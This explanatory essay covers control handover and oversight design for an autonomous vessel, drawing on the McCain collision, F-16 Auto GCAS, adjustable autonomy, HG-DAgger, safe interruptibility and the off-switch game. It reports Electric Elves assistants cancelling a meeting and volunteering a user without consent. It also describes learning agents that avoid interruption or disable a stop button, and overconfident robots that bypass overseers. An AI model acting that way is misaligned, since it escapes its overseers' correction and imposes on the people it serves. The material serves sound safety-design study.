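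Transferring control from one station to another should not move the rudder or change the engines' power. Control engineers call this a bumpless transfer. The McCain's rudder moved when the lee helm took over and, if the Navy's account is right, turned as far as it could go when the steering station at the stern took over. A new station should keep the rudder at its present angle until somebody gives an order. For the same reason, control of linked throttles should transfer together, and the throttles should stay linked unless someone deliberately separates them.

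Designers should label a recovery button with its result. "Steer from here" is harder to misread than "emergency override to manual", because a frightened person would have to remember what "manual" means. It's best to hand over control before reaching crowded water. The commanding officer had a sensible reason to split the helmsman's work, but the NTSB found that doing so close to other ships increased the risk. A vessel that will need a human pilot in a busy strait could request one half an hour before it gets there.

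These rules would not have dealt with everything that went wrong. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. The lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with different controls and had not slept the night before, and the crew's qualifications did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of control. But the NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely, according to the findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. In 2019, the Navy announced that it would replace such touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. One advantage of physical throttles is that a sailor can see and feel when one lever is further back than the other.

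### When the machine takes over from the pilot

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot for a few seconds if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to a 2015 article in Air Force Magazine. They often happened because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. Before Auto GCAS, engineers tried six warning systems without reducing the accident rate. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots got so many premature ones that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

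Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the system locates the aircraft on the map, builds a profile of the highest ground ahead and continually calculates the path an automatic recovery would follow. If that path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

The designers had to decide how late to act. They had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles and found that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. They then set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who is diving on purpose will nearly always have pulled up by then. If $T$ is the time left in which a recovery can still begin, the machine acts only when

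$$t_{\text{machine}} < T < t_{\text{pilot}}$$

where $t_{\text{pilot}}$ is the time a pilot would need to notice, understand, decide and act. Uber's car also delayed its response, but by the end of the delay its permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, lists the system's priorities as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a system that took the controls during a normal attack run would endanger the pilot, who would then turn it off and lose its protection. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it can't establish both that there is a danger and that intervening would help.

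The pilot has final authority over the ground collision avoidance system and can disable it. Before the system acts, chevrons converge on the display and a warning sounds. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists among its requirements that a recovery must let the pilot intervene and must not harm the pilot or damage the airframe. Pilots can also add to a recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick during the recovery, reached seven times the force of gravity and levelled off higher than the system would have managed alone.

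The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports that the system has significantly reduced crashes into the ground in military fighters, which manual warnings had failed to do. The FAA VAIL Project's undated page credits the F-16 system with many saves and reports no such crashes since its introduction. That can only be true of aircraft that had the system, because two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in late 2014, while installation was still under way.

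LeClair and colleagues want to bring the idea to light aircraft by connecting the system to autopilots already on the market. Their experimental version flew 53 times, for about 61 hours in total, with few unwanted activations. That low rate is encouraging, but 61 hours is far too little flying to measure how many crashes the system would prevent.

Automatic ground avoidance would be harder to copy at sea. The ground doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always safe, but a vessel that turns to avoid one ship may hit another or run onto a shoal. The Air Force had the same problem when it developed a companion system to prevent collisions between aircraft. That system has nine manoeuvres to choose from, and the two aircraft have to coordinate their recovery by radio. One of the nine locks the pilot's controls until the danger has passed, so the pilot briefly can't override the system. This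 may be justified when each aircraft's safety depends on the other making the agreed manoeuvre, but pilots give up much more control than ground avoidance requires.

### Finding mismatches at the design stage

Investigators found the McCain's problems after ten people had died. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such problems before a system is built. It treats the human and the machine as each repeating a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. It focuses on failures that arise where one passes something to the other.

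An analyst first draws both cycles side by side and marks every point where information or a command passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks standard questions, such as whether the person might use the machine's output as intended, rely on it for something it was not designed to do, or ignore it. The analyst also asks whether the output is accurate, whether it changes a lot when the input changes a little, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly in unfamiliar conditions. The analyst uses the answers to identify specific failures, then traces the causes and effects of each one.

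In their worked example, software at an imaginary airport recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the software might keep changing its recommendation, or produce one that the controller can't understand in time. The controller might then accept it without understanding it, or learn to ignore the software. The analyst works backwards from these problems and finds that small changes in the data could be causing the constant revisions.

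The watchstander could face the same mismatch. Suppose her vessel revises its route every 2 seconds and she needs 40 seconds to understand a proposal and decide. By the time she clicks "approve", the vessel has revised the route 20 times, so she may be approving a route she has never seen or one that no longer exists. An engineer who drew the two cycles would probably notice this, and could make the vessel hold a proposal steady while the watchstander considers it, unless a new danger appears. The engineer could also make the vessel switch routes only when the new one is better by some margin, so that it doesn't alternate between two nearly equal routes.

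The same exercise might have caught the McCain's steering transfer. One crossing would be the message that shows the helmsman which station has control, and an obvious question is what the helmsman would do if the message was missing or went unnoticed. This is easy to say in hindsight, though, and Larwood and colleagues have not tested whether their method helps analysts find more problems than older methods do. They present it as an addition to established safety engineering. Designers also can't use it to estimate how often a failure will occur or how long a tired crew will take to recover, so someone still has to test real operators in a simulator by transferring the steering unexpectedly.

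## How an operator guides a machine that keeps control

Most of the time, the watchstander wants to change what the vessel does without stopping it or steering it herself. She can give it a plan and some limits before it sets off, answer its questions on the way, or correct it and expect the correction to last.

### Calling a play

A sports coach can direct a whole team by naming a play, because the players have all learned the same playbook and can work out the details themselves. Christopher Miller, who developed the idea with Raja Parasuraman and others, wants operators to direct uncrewed military vehicles this way. The operator names a plan the machine already has, adds any limits that matter that day, and leaves the rest to the machine. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds of instruction and what the machine must do for the operator in return for each. The examples in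 the table are for the watchstander's vessel.

| Instruction | Example | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Be off the harbour entrance by six" | Achieve it by any means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | "Search this area in parallel lines" | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | "Stay out of the race area" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
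| Something to include | "Pass the north buoy on the way" | Include it, or report that it can't |
| A policy | "A short delay is better than a close pass" | Choose the outcome with the best score |

The difference between a plan and a goal matters when circumstances change. If the watchstander orders a search in parallel lines, the vessel will finish the lines even if the missing boat has probably drifted elsewhere. If she orders it to find the boat, it may search somewhere she didn't expect.

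Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator who chose "Airfield Denial" also had to give a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software had a built-in outline of such a mission (flying in, attacking and flying out) and could plan the rest. In extreme cases, the operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with only five selections. She could also add detail, for instance by choosing whether the aircraft flew in together or dispersed. If she picked a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reported that no plan would work.

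A policy covers unplanned situations by assigning values to outcomes. Suppose the watchstander's policy deducts 5 points for each hour of delay and 20 for each pass within half a mile of a fishing boat. The vessel will take a two-hour detour (10 points) to avoid a close pass, but it will make the close pass if the detour would take six hours (30 points). If she wants to rule out close passes regardless of the delay, she needs to forbid them outright.

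*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple playbook in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. In the first experiment, the playbook helped people win more often and finish sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could both call plays and direct robots by hand, though they reported slightly more workload.

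The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the commands were and whether a play could apply to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots, but the benefit disappeared with eight. One plausible reason is that choosing how to give a command takes attention, and people controlling eight robots had little left.

A play can also fit the situation badly. The vessel's search play might assume that a missing boat is drifting with the current when its engine still works. A watchstander who has called the play fifty times may forget this assumption, so the display should list a play's main assumptions when she selects it.

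*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, applies eight levels of automation to a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. At the level called "play delegation", the human sets goals and limits, the software picks a play, and the human has some time to veto it. Two naval experts tried interfaces for two other levels and did not clearly prefer either. The researchers then designed a mixture, which two more experts evaluated. In this design, the boats would carry out routine manoeuvres and report them afterwards, but would need human approval for safety-critical actions.

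In the detailed design, however, a "human-approved" action also goes ahead when a visible countdown runs out. The operator's silence then counts as approval, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Designers who want to require explicit approval should make the countdown end in a safe fallback instead.

### Asking, waiting and going ahead

However good the watchstander's instructions are, the vessel will sometimes face a decision that she could make better. It then has to choose whether to ask her, and what to do if she doesn't answer. A machine with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself, handing some decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back.

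Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes how asking a user for a decision went wrong in Electric Elves, a system that about ten people in their research group used in the second half of 2000. Each person had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch. The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room.

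The researchers added a time limit, so Friday acted on its own if it got no answer within five minutes. One Friday agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Friday was following a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

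Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. Suppose the machine asks the operator and will decide for itself at time $T$ if she hasn't answered. In slightly simplified notation, the expected value of this strategy is

$$EU(T) = \int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_M - W(T)]\int_T^\infty p(t)\,dt$$

where $p(t)$ describes how likely she is to answer at each moment, $Q_H$ and $Q_M$ are the values of the human's and the machine's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the cost of having waited until $t$. The first term covers the cases in which she answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

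Differentiating this gives a simple rule. The machine should keep waiting as long as

$$r\,(Q_H - Q_M) > W'(T)$$

where $r$ is the chance per second that she answers, given that she hasn't yet, and $W'(T)$ is the cost of one more second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the watchstander's decision is worth 100 points and the vessel's own is worth 60. At her desk, she takes 30 seconds on average to answer, and her chance of answering in the next second stays the same however long the vessel has waited. Each extra second therefore has a one-in-30 chance of gaining 40 points, an average gain of about 1.3. Waiting $t$ seconds loses $t^2/60$ points because the danger gets closer, so the next second loses about $t/30$. The vessel should stop waiting and act after 40 seconds, when that loss equals the average gain. This strategy is worth about 78 points on average, compared with 60 for acting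 immediately and 70 for waiting until she answers.

If the operator has left her desk and takes five minutes on average to respond, the vessel should wait only 4 seconds. Waiting indefinitely would be worth about −2,900 points. A fixed time limit can't suit both cases, which is why Friday's five-minute limit failed. Electric Elves users typically took five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device.

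If each second of waiting does the same harm and her chance of answering stays constant, the comparison never changes, so the vessel should either act immediately or wait until she answers. Scerri and colleagues proved a general version of this result, so a machine that waits indefinitely isn't always badly designed.

The machine can also give its operator more time to answer. Friday could postpone a meeting once, long enough for its user to answer, and the vessel could slow down. This is most useful when the operator is moderately likely to answer. If she will answer very soon anyway, the extra time helps little, and if she is unlikely to answer at all, the delay has its own drawbacks and probably won't bring an answer.

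The new version of Friday never repeated the earlier blunders. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and for most users they made at least half of the postponements themselves. Their remaining mistakes were mostly asking a few minutes too early. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. However, the users were a small group that included the system's designers. A bad decision about a meeting is also far easier to repair than a collision.

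The calculation also assumes that the machine has an accurate estimate of how good the operator's decision will be. The watchstander's answer is worth 100 points only if she understands the situation when she gives it. A countdown may lead her to give a faster but worse answer, and a vessel that measured only her speed would record that as an improvement.

### How a correction becomes information

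An operator's answer settles one decision. To avoid asking the same question again, the machine has to work out what the answer implies for other cases, and there are usually several possibilities.

In *Analogy and metareasoning*, Goel, Fitzgerald and Parashar (2020) describe a robot that learns a task with one set of objects and must repeat it with another. Suppose it has learned to stack cups and must now stack new ones. When it asks for help, the teacher hands it the next cup to use. The robot then knows which new cup corresponds to the old one, but the two may match in size, colour or both. The robot scores every possible way to match up the objects, discards those that contradict the hint, and compares the two best that remain. If their scores are close, it should ask for another hint.

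In simulated tasks with seven objects, this method solved significantly more problems after one to four hints than a method that used hints only to rule out matches. However, the simulated teacher never made a mistake, while a real teacher might, such as by handing over the wrong cup.

A person can also show a robot what they want by pushing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug across a table and someone pushes the arm down. An ordinary controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns the arm to its planned path. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) develops this approach further.

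The robot scores a path by features such as its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the robot chooses the path with the lowest weighted total. After a push, it works out how its planned path would look if it were bent in the direction of the push, then adjusts the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,[\Phi(\text{pushed path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})]$$

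Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Phi$ gives a path's features and $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose the weight on height starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and the push lowers the path from 40 centimetres to 30. The new weight is $0 - 0.05 \times (30 - 40) = 0.5$. This positive weight penalises higher paths, so the robot plans a lower one and still follows it after the person lets go.

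The same push may have moved the mug nearer to the laptop. Using the formula, the robot would then also learn that being near laptops is good, which the person almost certainly did not mean. In 2018, the same researchers proposed that the robot learn about one feature at a time. This avoids some of these mistakes but can miss part of a correction meant to change two features.

This ambiguity would arise if the watchstander dragged her vessel's planned track away from a fishing boat. She might want more room around all fishing boats or only around this one, or she might have noticed a shoal. The vessel could show the rule it has inferred, such as "Keep one mile from fishing boats", and let her correct it. Otherwise she may not find out about the rule until the vessel makes a long detour because of it.

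### Learning from takeovers

A machine can also learn from a takeover. The simplest way to teach a machine to drive is to record a human driver and train the machine to copy what the driver did in each situation. But a good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When the machine makes a small mistake, it reaches a situation it has no examples for, makes a bigger mistake, and so on.

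The DAgger algorithm deals with this by letting the half-trained machine drive some of the time while a human keeps providing the correct actions. At each moment, something like a weighted coin toss decides whose action the car carries out. This is unpleasant for a human driver, since the car responds to the wheel at one moment and ignores it the next. People may start to oversteer, and the machine then learns from those mistakes.

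*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The machine drives until the human sees it getting into danger and takes over by turning the wheel. The human has full control until the car is safe, then presses a button to hand control back. The algorithm adds only these recoveries to the training data, retrains the machine and repeats the process.

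It also learns when the machine is out of its depth. The machine consists of several neural networks, each of which proposes a steering angle and a speed. If their proposals vary widely, the situation is probably unlike the training data. Writing $v$ for the variance of each kind of proposal, the machine's "doubt" is

$$d = \sqrt{v_{\text{steering}}^2 + v_{\text{speed}}^2}$$

The algorithm records the doubt whenever the human takes over. It then averages the last quarter of these records, which come from the nearly finished machine, and uses the result as a threshold. Doubt above the threshold marks a situation as risky.

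Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road where the machine had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. In simulation, they started the trained machine in similar positions, with its initial doubt either below or above the threshold. It had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above. It also left the road about 20 times less often when it started below the threshold.

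Kelly and colleagues then trained machines on a real car, with simulated obstacles for safety. The HG-DAgger machine had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger machine had one collision and left the road once, while the machine that only copied recordings had one collision and left the road six times. But the two comparison machines drove only about a kilometre each, so a difference of one collision means little. Kelly and colleagues treated the result only as a sign that the method deserved more testing.

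The method depends on an attentive human. Kelly and colleagues warn that it isn't suitable where the human can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. Late takeovers could also distort the threshold. If a distracted operator takes over only when the car is already in trouble, the recorded doubt will probably be higher, and the machine will learn to treat more situations as safe. An operator's lost awareness could therefore affect the machine's behaviour long after her shift ends. (Experts and novices may also intervene at different moments, so it matters who does the teaching.)

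The doubt measure can fail too. Networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and because they agree, the measure would show little doubt.

### When a machine learns to avoid interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions and gradually favours those that lead to more reward. If interventions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid situations where people intervene, or even to disable the stop button.

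*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, because carrying is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for going outside falls from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors even on dry days, although its operators' priorities haven't changed.

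Their solution begins with how the interruption works. Instead of changing the robot's surroundings, the interruption temporarily replaces the robot's own choice of action with another, such as "stop". If $\pi$ is the robot's normal policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, the policy it actually follows is

$$\text{INT}(\pi) = \theta_t I\,\pi_{\text{INT}} + (1 - \theta_t I)\,\pi$$

Here $I$ is 1 when someone has called for an interruption and 0 otherwise, $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ is the behaviour the interruption imposes, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect.

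The robot is safely interruptible if, despite all the interruptions during its training, it ends up choosing actions as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. More exactly, let $V^*_t$ be the future reward that the best possible policy would earn from time $t$ without further interruptions, and $V^{\pi}_t$ the reward that the robot's own policy would earn. Starting from whatever situation the interrupted robot has reached, the gap must vanish over time:

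$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\,(V^*_t - V^{\pi}_t) = 0$$

This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever behaviour they impose, for some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises towards 1. A weaker definition requires only the average gap to vanish.

Whether a learning algorithm passes depends on how it values an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table $Q$ that estimates the future reward from each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After every step, they adjust the estimate towards a target, which is the reward $r$ plus a discounted estimate of what comes next:

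$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation $s'$, even if the robot doesn't take it. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, which may be one forced by an interruption. In the warehouse, Q-learning still values going outside at about 1, because carrying a box remains the best action there. Sarsa lowers the value to about 0.5, because half the time the next action is a forced stop.

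Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also found that Sarsa can be repaired simply, by calculating its target from an action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. They left open whether all learning algorithms could be repaired so easily. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy gradient methods, which adjust a machine's behaviour directly instead of through a table of values, are not safely interruptible, but a simple change sometimes fixes this. The same paper offers a test in which a simulated machine can earn more reward by stepping on a button that disables its interruptions, which a safely interruptible machine should not do.

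The proof requires the robot to keep exploring every situation, so interruptions can't always take effect while it is still learning. Orseau and Armstrong allow a schedule in which a stop command takes effect at step $t$ with probability $\theta_t = 1 - c/\ln t$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1, the robot has about a 7% chance of ignoring a stop command at its millionth step. If the operator keeps the button pressed, the chance that the robot ignores the command for two steps in a row is about 0.5%. Those odds might be acceptable for a robot in a padded laboratory, but a vessel near a ferry needs a stop command that always works, even if that means losing the guarantee about learning.

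The guarantee for Q-learning also applies only when the machine faces a limited set of situations that it can revisit again and again, and the open sea doesn't meet that condition. Supervising several machines is harder because interrupting one changes what the others encounter. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to groups of machines.

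Under safe interruptibility, a machine learns nothing from an interruption, whereas under HG-DAgger it learns mainly from interruptions. Either approach can be right, depending on whether the machine made a mistake. The warehouse robot did nothing wrong by going out in the rain, but a car heading for a parked vehicle did. The machine can't tell from the takeover alone whether it made a mistake, so a designer could give the operator a quick way to tell it, such as a choice between "Stop for now" and "Don't do this again".

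### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility makes a machine indifferent to interruptions. Another approach gives it a reason to allow them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know whether its human would want it. The robot can act without letting the human intervene, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

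Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a perfect overseer, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot benefits from the off switch because she knows something that it doesn't.

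Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) + 0.4 \times (-20)\,e = 6 - 14e$$

Deferring to the overseer is better than switching off only if $e$ is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The error rate depends on the overseer's attention and information as well as her ability. If the watchstander is alert and can see the vessel's reasons, she might be wrong 5% of the time, and deferring to her is worth 5.3. If she has just looked up from her paperwork and is wrong 30% of the time, deferring to her is worth only 1.8, even though she has the same authority and the same button.

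Her two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. If she allows a share $a$ of good actions and a share $b$ of bad ones, deferring is worth $6a - 8b$. The middle three rows of the next table use the acceptance rates from Mercado's experiment on plans for uncrewed vehicles. The students in that experiment had a different task with different stakes, so the values are only illustrative.

| Overseer | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of deferring |
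|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | −2.0 |
| Sees plans only | 76% | 45% | 1.0 |
| Sees plans and reasons | 87% | 33% | 2.6 |
| Also sees predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 3.8 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

An overseer who approves everything adds no value. In this example, better displays nearly quadruple the value of deferring, without changing the robot's decisions or the off switch.

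Whether the robot should defer also depends on its own certainty. If it is 90% sure the action is good, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth $9 - 11e$, so it should defer only if the overseer is wrong less than about 18% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the general problem that a robot that is very sure what an error-prone human wants has less reason to let her switch it off, while a very unsure robot defers so often that it is of little use.

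The probability in this calculation is the robot's own estimate. An overconfident robot could be 90% sure that a bad action is good and bypass the person who would have stopped it. The model therefore does not protect against a robot that is confidently wrong, so an engineer should not let the robot's estimate decide whether the off switch works.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human is at least somewhat rational and that the robot is trying to do what is good for her but is uncertain about what she wants. A robot with another fixed goal would have no such reason to defer. The simple version here has only one decision, a switch that always works, and no penalty for asking. If interrupting the watchstander and waiting for her answer carried a 2-point penalty, deferring would be worth $4 - 14e$, and her error rate would have to be below about 29% for that to be positive.

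*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to a series of decisions. At each one, the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to oversee it. The machine asks because of rewards it has learned rather than built-in uncertainty about what the human wants. It learns to defer when the risk is high and to act alone when doing so is safe, which spares the operator unnecessary questions. The original game is the special case in which the human always checks and can only permit the action or shut the machine down.

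The original model also gives the human all the relevant information about the action. In practice, the watchstander may know about a sailing race that the vessel's data omits, while the vessel has a radar track she hasn't looked at. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses this kind of case. A machine can always defer to a perfectly rational human who knows everything relevant, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself. The paper shows that between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine less willing to defer, so designers can't assume that a better-informed operator will get a more deferential machine.

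## How people and machines build a shared context

In the off-switch games, the human can only allow an action or stop it. A real watchstander can also tell the vessel what she knows, and the vessel can show her what its sensors have detected. If the exchange goes well, both act on more complete information than either had alone.

"Context" is a vague word for what people and machines exchange. *A General Context-Aware Framework for Improved Human-System Interactions* (Pfautz, Ganberg and colleagues, 2015) defines it as information, stated or inferred, about things, their surroundings and their interactions that may affect an interpretation or a decision. It adds that when an expert answers a designer's question with "it depends", whatever the answer depends on is probably context. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2019) reviews several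 definitions and acknowledges that nobody has settled what shared context means for a computer, or whether it improves performance.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the more precise idea of common ground, which includes only what is mutual. Suppose the watchstander has read that a sailing race will cross the vessel's route, and the vessel has downloaded the same notice. The information isn't mutual, because she can't tell that the vessel has it. She may waste time entering the race by hand, or she may assume next time that the vessel has a notice when it doesn't.

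### How partners establish, check and repair common ground

Clark and Brennan call the process of adding something to common ground "grounding". One person presents a message, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. The listener may have failed to notice the message, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard the words without understanding them, or understood it. A "Message delivered" receipt rules out only the first of these possibilities.

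A nod or an "uh-huh" is stronger evidence of understanding, and a fitting reply is stronger still because it shows how the listener took the question. Continued attention is also evidence. If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation would end. People avoid this by accepting a sensible next step as evidence of understanding. When the watchstander orders a turn and the route on her chart bends the right way, she needs no further acknowledgement.

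The evidence of understanding only has to be good enough for the purpose. A rough understanding is enough for gossip, but a telephone number has to be exact. In Clark and Edward Schaefer's study of British directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, and operators always broke long numbers into groups.

People also try to keep down the total effort for both partners. It is often quicker for a speaker to give a rough description and let the listener ask about it than to compose a perfect sentence. When something goes wrong, speakers prefer to correct themselves, since a correction from the listener takes extra turns. A watchstander can likewise send a short, imperfect instruction if the vessel's software can recognise an ambiguity and ask about it.

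The medium affects how much effort it takes to build a shared context. Two people in a room can each see what the other is looking at and time a "yes" to the exact word they are confirming. People exchanging text messages can do neither, although they can reread what was written. People also read meaning into pauses, and over a satellite link a pause could mean that the vessel is still calculating or that the message never arrived. If the vessel replied "Received, replanning," the watchstander would know that the message had arrived and the vessel was still calculating.

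### An exchange about a buoy

Suppose the watchstander knows that about forty yachts will race around a buoy called East Mark between two and four o'clock. The vessel's route passes 0.6 miles south of the buoy's charted position. The vessel's radar shows that the buoy has dragged its anchor and now floats 0.4 miles farther south, 0.2 miles from the route. The software has logged this as a minor chart error because nothing in its data connects the buoy with a race, and the watchstander hasn't read the log.

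An operator types an instruction for an autonomous vessel to stay half a mile from East Mark until four o'clock because of a yacht race. If the vessel measures from the mark's charted position instead of its actual one, its route already satisfies the instruction, so it replies "Accepted" and keeps heading straight for the yachts. The reply does harm because it leads her to think the yachts are safe and gives her a reason to stop checking.

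In a better design, the vessel replies that East Mark is 0.4 miles south of its charted position and asks which position she means. This repair also gives her a fact she lacked. She answers that the yachts will round the buoy wherever it is now. The vessel then draws a new route half a mile south of the buoy's actual position and marks the area as closed until four. She can see from the route that her instruction had the effect she wanted.

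Her reason is worth recording as well as her instruction. If the cameras show no yachts at three o'clock, the vessel could ask whether the race is still on. If only a distance and a time had been recorded, the absence of yachts would give it no reason to ask.

### What joint work requires of a machine

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich set out four requirements for people who work together, then asked what it would take for a machine to meet them.

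One requirement is the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. Drivers on a public road have such a compact. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may break the usual rules, but can turn on the hazard lights to tell others not to expect normal driving. A vessel that can no longer hold its position should give a similar warning before it starts to drift.

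The partners must also be able to predict each other, because each plans around what the other will do. Adaptive software makes this harder. If the vessel keeps changing its alerts to suit the watchstander's habits, she can't learn what to expect, and she may become reluctant to change her own habits. The vessel also needs some estimate of how soon she will answer a question.

Directability means one partner can deliberately adjust what another is doing as conditions and priorities change. Klein, Woods and their co-authors recommend policies, which are limits an operator can impose on a running machine without rewriting its code. If an autonomous vessel has been misjudging small boats, its operator could immediately forbid it to pass within a mile of one.

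The remaining requirement is common ground, and they illustrate it with an Army exercise they observed. An important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to check. The display showed everyone the same information but gave him no evidence that anyone had taken it in.

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) concedes that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. At best, a future machine might take part as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions too literally and missing hints. Software has become much better at conversation since then, but the compact concerns what a partner does after agreeing, such as telling the others when it can't do its part. The paper argues for its ten challenges from studies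 of human teams and aviation incidents. It doesn't measure how much performance improves when a machine meets one of them.

### Working out who depends on whom

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns "common ground", which engineers can't build directly, into a list of things they can build. The method starts from how the human and machine depend on each other. A dependency is hard if the job can't be done without help, and soft if help only makes the work faster or more reliable. Remarks such as "I'm running late" or "It has started to rain" help with soft dependencies. Johnson and colleagues think great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

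The designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skill and sensing each one requires. The designer then gives the performer a colour rating for each requirement. Green means the performer can meet it alone, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some ability but not enough, and red that it has none. The possible helper gets a separate rating. Green means the helper would improve efficiency, yellow that she would improve reliability, orange that her help is essential, and red that she can't help. The table applies this method to the watchstander's vessel.

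| What the task takes | Vessel as performer | Watchstander as helper | What follows for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rudder corrections every second | Green | Red | The vessel must do this reliably by itself |
| Recognising small boats on camera | Yellow | Yellow | Show her the doubtful image and let her name the object |
| Planning a route around a race | Orange | Orange | Let her mark the race on the chart, then show her the new route |
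| Working out the fastest route | Green | Green | Let her suggest a short cut, but don't wait for one |

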